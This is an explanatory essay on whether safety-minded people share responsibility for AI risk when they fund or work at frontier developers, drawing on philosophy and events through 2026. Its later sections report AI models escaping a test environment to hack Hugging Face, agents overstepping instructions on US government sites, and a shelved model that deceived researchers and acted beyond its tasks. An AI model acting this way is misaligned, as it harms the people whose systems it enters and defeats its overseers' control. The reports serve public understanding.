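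Christiano and the critic also disagreed about who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano pointed out that a team under another researcher, John Schulman, had built ChatGPT, and thought Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good without him. The critic considered this weak evidence because Schulman was himself partly motivated by safety. Teams at companies with no connection to this circle would have been better evidence, but apart from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, the critic knew of no other leading developer that had built its own RLHF system by then. Christiano also remembered that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to had thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, which supports the critic's view. If he was right, they were unlikely to try it soon, although someone would probably have done so once language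 models became good enough to sell.

In early 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that became notorious for threatening and insulting users. The critic took this as a sign that the alternatives to RLHF were not good enough for a commercial product. But this inference relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. We also can't tell from one bad chatbot how well the alternatives would have worked after another year of effort.

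Christiano made two concessions that matter more than the argument over Sydney. The research he had hoped to build on RLHF needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on other things. He also thought the stronger complaint was that safety-motivated people had helped train large language models at all. That complaint applies to the GPT-3 work that Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI, which is much harder to defend as safety research than RLHF.

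Karnofsky noted in 2025 that RLHF and related techniques had since become very popular, and that some people took this as proof that they were commercial inventions rather than safety measures. Their popularity doesn't prove that, since a good safety measure could also be profitable. It does show that companies had a commercial reason to develop RLHF, which makes it more likely that one of them would have done so eventually. It doesn't show whether that would have taken another six months or five years.

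### When safety scores rise on their own

Models can also become safer as they become more capable, without any special safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (July 2024) tested how often this happens. They gave 26 chat models a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and combined each model's results into one capabilities score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that score and their ranking on various safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and −100% that one was the reverse of the other.

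| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
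| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the correlation between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, is 81.5%. So MT-Bench and TruthfulQA measured much the same thing as ordinary tests of ability. A developer could raise its scores on them by training a larger model and present the increase as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. But more capable models did worse on sycophancy, as they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

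These results help us judge how replaceable a researcher's work is. If a score rises whenever a company builds a better model, ordinary commercial progress may have raised it without her. If she raises it by making the model better at everything, she is also doing capabilities work. Research on sycophancy is more likely to add something that commercial progress would not, because in 2024 sycophancy was getting worse as models improved.

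But we can't infer from a correlation across 26 models what any particular piece of research did. RLHF might have made models safer in ways that MT-Bench does not measure. These models are also old now, so the figures may not hold for current ones. The advice to measure whether a safety test tracks capabilities, instead of assuming that it does not, has lasted better. Ren and colleagues found that intuition was a poor guide even for closely related tests. One common measure of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right) had a 95.5% correlation with capabilities and almost duplicated accuracy, while another had a correlation of only 20.1%.

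Karnofsky goes further and doubts that anyone can be confident their AI safety work will turn out well in the long run. A promising method might draw people away from a better one, or make a company feel safe enough to go ahead when it should have stopped. He thinks the odds that a given project helps are barely better than even. If he is right, nobody could have known in 2017 that influence over OpenAI would reduce the risk at all, let alone by enough to make up for a day.

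### If someone else would have done it

Suppose Anna pays for a factory that poisons a village's well. If she had not, Ben would have paid the same day, and the villagers would have been just as ill. The same difficulty arises if Anna and Ben both pay and either cheque would have been enough. Philosophers call the outcome in that second case overdetermined, because it has more causes than it needs.

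For a consequentialist this settles the matter, since Anna's payment changed nothing. Non-consequentialists can also give her defence some weight, because the point of a duty not to harm the villagers is presumably to protect them, and refusing to pay would not have protected them. Now suppose that Anna makes the factory filter half its waste, which Ben would not have done. Fewer villagers fall ill because she paid. If they had known this beforehand, they would have wanted her to pay, and it would be strange to forbid it for their sake. Likewise, the best argument for the 2017 grant is that if OpenAI was going to get the money anyway, it was better for it to come from someone who would use a board seat to argue for safety.

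But if Anna is not responsible for funding the factory because Ben would have done it, and Ben is not responsible because he didn't, then nobody is responsible, even though Anna funded it. The villagers would be right to complain to her. She could reply that they are no worse off than they would have been without her money, which may reduce what she owes them. But like the Dresden airmen, she cannot say that she had nothing to do with the harm.

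Both arguments can be right because they answer different questions. Ben affects whether Anna made things worse, but not whether she took part. The filter may justify taking part if it was her reason for paying, as Gardner requires, and if it worked. Open Philanthropy can meet the first condition, since it wrote in 2017 that its case for the grant depended on influencing OpenAI.

When so much is at stake, the excuse that others would have given the money also works only if it is nearly certain that they would have. Suppose there was a 90% chance that other donors would have replaced the grant in full, and a 10% chance that the grant brought AI forward by a day. On the invented figures above, the expected number of deaths falls from 80,000 to 8,000, which is still far too many to ignore. Musk's unpaid pledge shows that backup donors can be unreliable.

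Another problem arises when the people who would step in reason the same way. If you drop litter because one more wrapper makes no difference, and everyone like you does too, the park fills up with rubbish. Karnofsky accepts this argument about litter but denies that it applies to AI. He argues that most of the people racing to build AI are not reluctant and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the argument might have applied better in 2019 or 2021, when there were only a few serious companies and their leaders were more worried. Karnofsky agreed that this suggestion had some merit.

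It fits the 2017 grant even better, because OpenAI's other big donor, Musk, had also warned publicly about the dangers of AI. Musk and Open Philanthropy could each have said that OpenAI would find the money elsewhere. Together they gave about $68 million, more than half of the donations OpenAI received between 2016 and 2019.

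## Can the aim of reducing risk justify working for a developer?

Wanting to reduce the risk can justify some jobs at a frontier developer, mainly safety jobs that lower the danger to everyone. It is a weaker defence of capabilities jobs, and it does not show that the developer itself is doing right. Even a safety researcher has to rely on her own estimate of whether her work does more good than harm, and she is badly placed to judge that.

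### Carlsmith's case for joining

When Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, he defended three views that seem hard to reconcile. He thought that Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, that joining the company could be right even if it was not good on balance, and that no private company, including Anthropic, should be in a position to impose the risks of AI development on everyone alive.

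He based the first view on what a developer can do better than outsiders. It can study the most capable models and publish the results, show the public how they misbehave, set an example for other companies, and call for regulation with unusual credibility. Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do these things, and that the benefits outweigh the harm from the speed and competition it adds to the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits that the comparison is tricky, since Anthropic's staff would be doing something else in that world. He is also wary of hopes that depend on Anthropic crippling its own business for the sake of safety.

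The second view is about the employee. Carlsmith expects most people who join a company to strengthen whatever it is already doing, so working for a harmful company is usually harmful. But a safety researcher may push it in another direction. He thinks Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, for example, seem right to work on safety at Anthropic. He relies partly on intuition here and does not try to settle when it is permissible to work for a harmful institution.

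The three views are consistent because each compares a different pair of situations. An example with invented numbers illustrates this. It starts from a 10% risk of catastrophe, which also matches the typical machine learning researcher's estimate of the risk of losing control of advanced AI in a 2022 survey, according to Fortune (2026).

| Situation | Risk if the company helps overall | Risk if the company does harm overall |
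|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligence until it is safe | 1% | 1% |
| The race goes on without the company | 11% | 9% |
| The company takes part, without the new researcher | 10% | 10% |
| The company takes part, with the new researcher | 9.9% | 9.9% |

The first row is why Carlsmith wants a global agreement to hold back. Comparing the second and third rows shows whether the company does good, and comparing the last two shows whether she does. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, makes a similar point about Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), where he writes that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

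In the right-hand column, the researcher reduces the risk by a tenth of a point while working for a company that increases it by one point. On Kutz's theory of complicity, she is taking part in what the company does, so she needs a justification for taking part as well as a good effect.

### The case against joining

Joe Rogero wrote in 2025 that when several promising software engineers asked him whether to work at a frontier developer, he always answered "No". He thinks these companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman AI closer before anyone knows how to make it safe. In his view, most of their safety work helps them build the next model or gives them an excuse to do so. He grants that Anthropic and DeepMind have published landmark safety research. But he doubts that one more researcher would improve the odds much, and she might have to sign an agreement that stops her from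 taking a useful discovery elsewhere.

Some people join a developer hoping to raise the alarm from inside. Rogero replies that companies will restrict their most sensitive information to senior staff, and that a whistleblower usually gets only one chance. There may also be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders, so the whistleblower may wait for better evidence until it is too late. Others join for the work experience, but Rogero thinks anyone a developer would hire for research is probably good enough to do research elsewhere.

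If everyone who worries about AI followed Rogero's advice and stayed away from developers, the company that builds superintelligence would have nobody on its staff trying to make it safe. Rogero would rather governments stopped the companies altogether, and he urges people to work on that. But until governments do so, somebody will still have to apply safety research to the companies' models.

Remmelt Ellen, who had earlier questioned the funding of OpenAI, thinks that even safety research at these companies is harmful on balance. In Ellen's *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, the first reason is that researchers cannot keep up with all the ways in which larger and better connected models might interact with the world. That would make their work futile, but it would not make it harmful. The other reasons are more damaging:

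- Safety methods help turn models into products, and studies of dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for new ones.
- Managers under competitive pressure can move a safety researcher to other work, and she must then comply or lose her job.
- Her presence helps the company recruit idealistic engineers and reassure politicians.

A researcher can answer the second of these by being ready to leave. The first depends on what she works on.

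Ellen also thinks it is a mistake to treat this as an individual decision. If the whole AI safety community refused these jobs, the public would see that something was wrong. One commenter replied that colleagues tend to converge on shared beliefs, so a company with many worried employees will take the danger more seriously than one without them. The commenter would even encourage worried people to take capabilities jobs, because managers can dismiss a safety researcher's warning as part of her job, but not an engineer's. This is plausible, but it depends on whether worried insiders have changed what developers do.

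### The belief that one must stay ahead

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to work on training models to use computers, and later led a team that built tools for its researchers. He left in late summer 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how a sincere wish to reduce the danger from AI can speed up the race to build it.

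People who believe that their company is more likely than its rivals to do good start to see keeping it ahead as a moral duty, and any safety rule that might make it lose the lead as dangerous. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. Eventually it came to see faster progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, as desirable. It also withdrew a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

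Zarkesh credits Anthropic with some sacrifices. It let outside evaluators work inside the company, delayed its next big training run and moved many capabilities researchers to safety work. But he finds its overall effect hard to justify, because he thinks it has accelerated the race considerably and that its hostility to its competitors and to China has made cooperation harder.

Zarkesh believes the two problems are connected. Anthropic's case for racing rests largely on not trusting anyone else to lead, so thinking better of OpenAI would weaken that case. Its staff therefore have a motive to think badly of OpenAI, and people who see themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work may be doing harm. Zarkesh writes that he did not realize how much this had affected his own reasoning until he left.

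This is one man's account, and he has his own reasons for wanting to believe he was right to resign. But it exposes a weakness in the only justification for building superintelligence that Carlsmith considers viable, which is that somebody else may build it anyway. The people at a developer who make that judgement have the most reason to want it to be true, because it would justify their work.

It is also unclear what being ahead would achieve. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) interprets Anthropic's plan as racing to the most capable AI it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If Anthropic's racing has brought forward AI development across the industry by more than a month, the pause will not make up for the lost time.

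Zarkesh does not want Anthropic to close. He thinks it is in an extraordinary position to influence AI for the better if it can trust its rivals enough to agree on slowing down. So his letter supports Carlsmith's hopes for what a developer could do, but also gives a reason to doubt that Anthropic will do it.

### The advice from 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. For *Anonymous advice*, it asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce the danger from AI should take a job that advances AI capabilities. Eleven people answered, and 80,000 Hours used their answers for a career guide published in June 2023. Four of the 11 were broadly in favour of being open to such jobs, three said it depended on the job or the person, and four were sceptical or opposed.

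One of those in favour argued that, since about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, one more researcher would add only about 1/6,000 to the field and might later use what she had learned to make AI safer. The same person warned that this argument did not excuse large funders. It may not excuse the best researchers either because, as one of the sceptics observed, a few very talented people account for a lot of the progress.

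An opponent argued that faster AI progress uses up time that safety research cannot get back. Suppose a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without advanced AI to study and 10 years with it, and humanity will survive only 5 years after inventing advanced AI. Researchers can solve half the problem in those 5 years, so they must solve the other half beforehand, which takes 10 years. Inventing advanced AI sooner leaves them less time to do that.

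One person who said that it depended cared most about trust between developers. This person would support a capabilities job for someone who could, without deceiving anyone, make a major developer think it 1% less likely that another would betray it. A 0.1% reduction might be too small to justify the job, and 10% would be more than enough. Nobody could measure such a change, but this person raised Zarkesh's worry three years before Zarkesh did.

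These answers are now mainly of historical interest. They are also weak evidence of how common each view was, because 80,000 Hours deliberately asked people who disagreed and half of them did not reply.

80,000 Hours' current advice, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), is that "it's complicated". It last revised the guide substantially in August 2024, after several senior safety staff had left OpenAI. It thinks jobs in safety research, information security and some kinds of policy can be among the best available. But it advises people to avoid most other jobs, including capabilities research, marketing and human resources, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about helping it succeed. It also tells readers that its largest funder is the grantmaker co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president.

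### The lesser evil

A lesser-evil justification says that a normally wrong act is permitted because it prevents something much worse. In a 1973 essay against utilitarianism, the philosopher Bernard Williams described a case very similar to taking one of these jobs. George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, has small children and poor health and cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the research more enthusiastically.

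A utilitarian would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this failed to take George seriously as a person. George has built his life around certain commitments, including his opposition to these weapons, and the utilitarian expects him to set that opposition aside as soon as someone else's plans make it useful to do so. Williams also thought that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions rather than other people's.

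George's case is like that of Leo, the capabilities engineer, if Leo says that a more reckless engineer would otherwise take his place. But George does good only by being worse at the job than the other chemist. Rogero, discussing the same excuse, says he would not want humanity's future to depend on "my not being too good at my job". 80,000 Hours notes that being offered a job is a reason to think you would do it better than the next candidate. Leo could work slowly on purpose, but he would be deceiving his employer and probably could not keep it up for long.

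Priya, the safety researcher, has a better argument than George because she does good by doing her job well. But her work may also do harm. Suppose it adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk by helping the company release models sooner, and removes 0.3 points by making them safer. The risk falls from 10% to 9.9%. If adding to the risk is normally wrong, this is a weak lesser-evil justification, because she removes only one and a half times as much risk as she adds. Foot would not let a judge execute one innocent man even to save five. William Saunders suggests that benefits should outweigh risks by ten to one, which would require Priya to remove 2 points.

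In *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, an article for 80,000 Hours, MacAskill (2017) concludes that choosing directly and seriously harmful work is nearly always a mistake, even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harm. The article's examples include joining a factory farm to make conditions less bad and working in a dangerous biotechnology laboratory to blow the whistle. 80,000 Hours does not rule out such jobs completely but worries that people can use this kind of reasoning to justify almost anything.

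### Double effect

The doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas, gives weight to what a person intends. It can permit an act with a bad effect if four conditions hold: the act is not wrong in itself, the person does not intend the bad effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is large enough to justify the bad. Philosophers often use it to explain why a pilot may sometimes bomb a weapons factory knowing that the explosion will kill people nearby, but may not bomb the same people to frighten their government into surrender.

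Priya easily meets the second and third conditions. She wants safe models, and she would be just as satisfied if her work did not speed up their release. Leo probably meets them too. He may need a powerful model to keep a careful company ahead, but he does not need it to be dangerous. Someone who hoped that a small disaster would frighten governments into acting would not meet them, because the harm would be part of the plan.

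But nearly everyone in the industry meets these conditions. Even the most reckless executive does not want his model to kill people, and he would not benefit if it did. Careful and careless developers therefore can't be distinguished by their intentions, and whether double effect permits what they do depends mostly on the last condition.

Michael Walzer thought that soldiers must not only avoid intending civilian deaths but also try to reduce them, even at some risk to themselves. This is a useful standard for Priya. If she could do equally good research at a university, a non-profit or a government institute without helping to release a model, she should go there, even for much less pay. If she needs access to the company's unreleased models, she should still keep any discovery that would speed up AI development from other developers. And when her results are a reason to delay a release,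 she should say so, even if this harms her career.

### Lowering everyone's risk

There is a better argument for Priya than either of these, and another of Williams's examples helps to explain it. Jim, a botanist, arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, the soldiers will shoot all twenty. The villagers beg him to accept, and Williams thought he probably should.

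Jim's choice is easier than the judge's because it leaves nobody worse off. Before he picks someone, each villager has a 5% chance of being shot if he accepts the offer and a 100% chance if he refuses. The man he shoots would have died anyway, whereas the judge's victim would have lived.

Priya can say something similar. If the danger is extinction, everyone alive faces the same 10% risk, and she lowers it for each of them to 9.9%. With 8 billion people, the expected number of lives saved is

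8,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 8,000,000.

The eight million are spread evenly, so each person's own chance of dying falls by a tenth of a percentage point, and each has a self-interested reason to want Priya to take the job. By contrast, a surgeon who kills one healthy man and uses his organs to save five patients lowers the average risk of death among the six from 83% to 17%, but raises the healthy man's risk from zero to 100%. The healthy man has a complaint against the surgeon that remains valid despite the benefit to the others, while nobody has such a complaint against Priya.

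She still does harm. Without her, catastrophe would come in 100 of 1,000 equally likely futures. She prevents it in three of those and causes it in two others, which leaves 99. In the two she causes, people would die because she took the job. But a vaccine can also kill someone who would never have caught the disease, and we do not usually think this makes it wrong to offer it to people whose own chances it improves. She does not need Saunders's ten-to-one ratio, because such ratios matter most when one person is harmed for another's benefit, and here the same people bear the risk and get the protection.

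This reasoning has limits, because an act can improve everyone's chances beforehand and still wrong somebody. Before anyone knew who would fall ill, everybody might improve their chances of survival by agreeing that surgeons could kill one healthy person whenever it would save five. Most people would still think it wrong for a surgeon to do it. By then he would know whom he was killing, and he would be using that person's body to save the others. Priya never has to do either, so her case is closer to the vaccine case.

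The argument also works only for dangers that everyone shares. Suppose Priya's research makes extinction less likely but also makes the model good enough for an army to use in choosing targets. The people living near those targets may now be in more danger. She cannot tell them that their own risk has fallen, and has to go back to arguing that the good she does for others is great enough to justify the risk to them.

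The vaccine comparison raises the question of consent, because people can refuse a vaccine. Fortune's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) takes its title from a complaint by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic. Nobody has asked the public whether it accepts the gamble, and slightly improving the odds does not change that.

This objection is stronger against the company than against Priya. A patient who refuses an operation avoids its risks, but Priya cannot exempt people who object from the risk the company imposes. They will face it whether or not she takes the job, and she only affects how bad it is. She can reasonably presume that they would prefer a lower risk, but not that they want the company to exist. If she relies on what people would agree to, she should also want them to have a real say, and support laws that would let them stop her employer. Carlsmith accepts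 something like this, since he supports efforts to ensure that no company can impose such a risk.

### If she is wrong about the effect

So far we have assumed that Priya knows her work lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. In practice, it might raise the risk by the same amount. If there is a 55% chance that she lowers it and a 45% chance that she raises it, the expected fall is only 0.01 points, though that is still an enormous benefit, equivalent to 800,000 lives. But if the true chance of helping is 49%, the expected risk rises by 0.002 points, or 160,000 deaths. Karnofsky thinks the odds that a safety project helps are barely better than even, so Priya could mistake a very harmful job for a very good one by slightly overestimating its chance of helping.

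Uncertainty about whether a job will reduce risk is not enough reason to refuse it, because staying away can also make things worse. But someone judging their own job is likely to err in its favour, since pay, shares and friendships all make it easier to conclude that the job does good. One of the people 80,000 Hours consulted in 2023, who broadly favoured these jobs, had noticed that people at developers tend to come to think alignment will be fairly easy, and suspected that this was partly motivated reasoning. Another warned that someone could lose their fear of AI without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start.

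A cautious person might therefore want the expected benefit to exceed the expected harm by some margin. If Priya counts each point of risk she adds as twice as bad as a point she removes, she needs at least a two-in-three chance of helping. Regulators seem to require a margin too, since one would be unlikely to approve a vaccine for healthy people that killed two for every three it saved. This does not establish an exact ratio, but a safety researcher who thinks her work is only slightly more likely to help than to harm should probably look for another job.

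Priya can also make her judgement more reliable. 80,000 Hours advises employees to keep friends outside the company and enough savings to leave. Carlsmith had published many of his views about AI before he joined Anthropic, so he and others can compare his later opinions with them. He plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company, and says he hopes to admit it and leave if he decides joining was a mistake. He would not promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', since good arguments might persuade him. Priya could go further and write down, before she starts, what the company would have to do to make her resign.

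### When rivals reason the same way

Ellen asked 80,000 Hours whether it had noticed that staff at three competing developers could all use the same argument for moving faster than less cautious people. Suppose the risk is 10% while all three take part in the race, 10.5% if any one of them drops out, and 1% if they all stop. Each developer is then right that dropping out alone would increase the risk, but together they keep it ten times as high as it would be if they all stopped.

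Carlsmith agrees that a company should sometimes follow the policy it wants everyone in its position to follow. But he thinks some developers would continue regardless of what others did, so restraint by Anthropic would not lead them to hold back. Karnofsky makes much the same point. Their reply is good if they have judged Anthropic's rivals correctly, but Zarkesh doubts that they have.

Events in 2026 give Zarkesh some support. Fortune reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, called for tools to slow down automated AI development. OpenAI later published figures showing how well its models predict text, which developers normally keep private because they reveal how fast a company is progressing. Zarkesh calls this an "olive branch" because such figures could help developers agree on a common pace, though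 he adds that OpenAI may have preferred a measure that suited it. These events don't prove that the companies would stop together, but a developer that justifies racing on the grounds that its rivals refuse to stop has to find out whether they would still refuse, and make them a serious offer.

The objection also applies to Leo. If engineers at every developer work harder because engineers elsewhere are less careful, they all reach dangerous models sooner. The objection applies much less to Priya. If her counterparts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind copy her reasoning, each company gets another person trying to make its models safe. That could still do harm if safer models encouraged all three companies to release them sooner, but the value of her work does not depend on her rivals being reckless.

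## Have safety-minded insiders changed what developers do?

Safety-minded insiders have probably helped delay a few models, and they have made the danger of AI a much bigger public issue. But most of the delays lasted only weeks, and most came after models had acted without authorisation on other people's computers. Safety-minded staff have not, in any public case, made a frontier developer abandon a plan its executives were determined to carry out.

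The argument for taking a safety job depends on insiders' record of influencing developers, because Priya's work lowers everyone's risk only if it changes what her company does.

### Before 2026

Holden Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board, which came with the 2017 grant, was an early attempt to influence a developer from inside. Someone on Open Philanthropy's side has said that he made room for safety and governance on the board and encouraged the other leaders to think about both, but that one director's effect is hard to show. No public evidence connects him with a particular decision.

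Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2021. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They did not accuse him of a specific safety failure. The board had the legal power to replace him, but it could not run the company without its staff, and more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and two of the other three directors lost their seats.

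OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, asked for resources rather than control of the company. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had no way to enforce the promise. People familiar with the team's work told reporters that it never received anything like that share. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike complained that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI broke up the team.

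### Anthropic's pledge and the July letter

Anthropic once promised to halt the development of its models if it could not control their risks. This could have given its safety staff more power, because an employee who found an uncontrolled risk could have cited the promise and insisted that the company stop. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). It argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe.

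Some of the people who removed the promise may have been safety-motivated themselves, since Karnofsky's job at Anthropic is to help design its safety policy and several of the founders share his fears. Safety-minded insiders can therefore weaken a safeguard as well as strengthen one.

In July 2026, employees of several AI developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing automated AI development, in which AI does much of the research itself. They explained in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* that the list of signatories had passed 1,200 names by 29 July, and it had passed 1,300 by September.

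The signatories asked only for the ability to slow down later, though some news reports described this as a call for a slowdown. They did not ask their own employers to do anything. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT and who now works at another AI company, commented that he would like developers to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world has to coordinate to slow down if it is to survive.

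The letter is a poor test of whether staff can influence executives, because many executives signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Their signatures support Joe Carlsmith's hope that developers could call for regulation with unusual credibility. They also mean that people who already run these companies were asking somebody else to make it possible for them to stop.

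The US government did little. In September President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI's dangers and coordinate on safety. But he then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

OpenAI has since moved closer to the signatories' position. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* lists pacing the frontier as one of three policy aims, with concrete proposals to follow. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman went further, writing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Neither document obliges OpenAI to slow down now, but employees can quote both if the company later resists a common limit.

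### Pauses in training

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. The models escaped the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it. That same month, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models.

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI also moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller ones continued. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic had then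 halted some of its own reinforcement learning.

OpenAI paused again on 25 September, hours after it disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Some had found developer keys for Department of Education data. Others had taken public information from the financial regulator and posted it elsewhere online. The agents do not seem to have disclosed anything secret. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to need to pause again.

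These decisions gave safety staff time and computing power. The Chinese article *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) describes the monitoring system that OpenAI introduced around the August pause, which is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. The article also reports a sceptical view that outsiders cannot tell a pause for safety from a training run that has gone badly or from marketing. Investors were also putting pressure on OpenAI because they were disappointed that its revenue had grown only 18% in a quarter. That pressure made a real pause more expensive, but it also gave the company a reason to want a flattering explanation for any delay.

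The August pause delayed OpenAI only briefly. On 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, which was itself soon to become the most capable model OpenAI had released, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated Astra "Critical" for hacking ability. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra that month with stronger safeguards.

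Nolan thinks the pauses were partly a response to growing concern inside the companies, including the July letter. But Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* attributes the August pause to the attack on Hugging Face and early tests of Astra's hacking ability. Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic also suggests that incidents mattered more than staff opinion. OpenAI, which had had the most notorious incident, paused first and announced more pauses. Yet Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, thought Anthropic's employees understood the stakes much better than OpenAI's. If staff concern had been the main cause, Anthropic would probably have paused first.

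Anthropic paused some training six months after withdrawing its pledge to halt, so a company can do so without having promised to. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause as long as people followed its guardrails. But Anthropic halted only part of its training while it fixed a test environment, a much smaller step than it had once promised.

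### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for the insider's defence. The company had planned to launch it in October 2026 and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

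This is how Priya hopes her job will work. Researchers tested a model and found that it behaved badly, so OpenAI held it back. Without people who knew how to look for deception, the company might not have found it before customers did.

But OpenAI had other reasons to shelve the model. Few customers want an assistant that lies to them and uses their apps without permission. OpenAI had also paused training three days earlier, and another incident would have been embarrassing. The decision did not keep a similar model off the market for long, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its researchers may have corrected the faults by then, in which case the delay served its purpose.

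Some invented numbers show how far this should change our minds. Suppose that a company whose safety staff have real power would shelve such a model 80% of the time, and that a company whose safety staff have none would do so 50% of the time, for commercial reasons. Someone who began by thinking the two kinds of company equally likely should now put the chance that OpenAI's staff have real power at

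(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 62%.

That is a modest change. A larger sacrifice by the company, such as giving up a profitable and apparently safe model over a danger that only the safety team believed in, would be stronger evidence, but nobody has reported one.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In early September 2026 he resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought Anthropic was sincere but had trapped itself in a race by believing nobody else would act responsibly. He also thought no company could safely build AI that surpasses people unless governments intervened or there was a coordinated slowdown.

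Two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought the risk from current models was low, but wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, gave no figure but wrote that developers' more senior employees were the most worried, and that researchers could only "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

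Hubinger's estimate works out at a little over 1% a year if the danger is constant. It is one person's judgement, and such estimates are rough. In the 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical estimate was 5% for AI causing extinction or something as bad, but 10% for the same outcome through losing control of AI, which is only one way it could happen. Hubinger's view still matters for judging complicity because of his position. After he and Marks had spoken, their colleagues could hardly claim not to know what the people in charge of safety believed.

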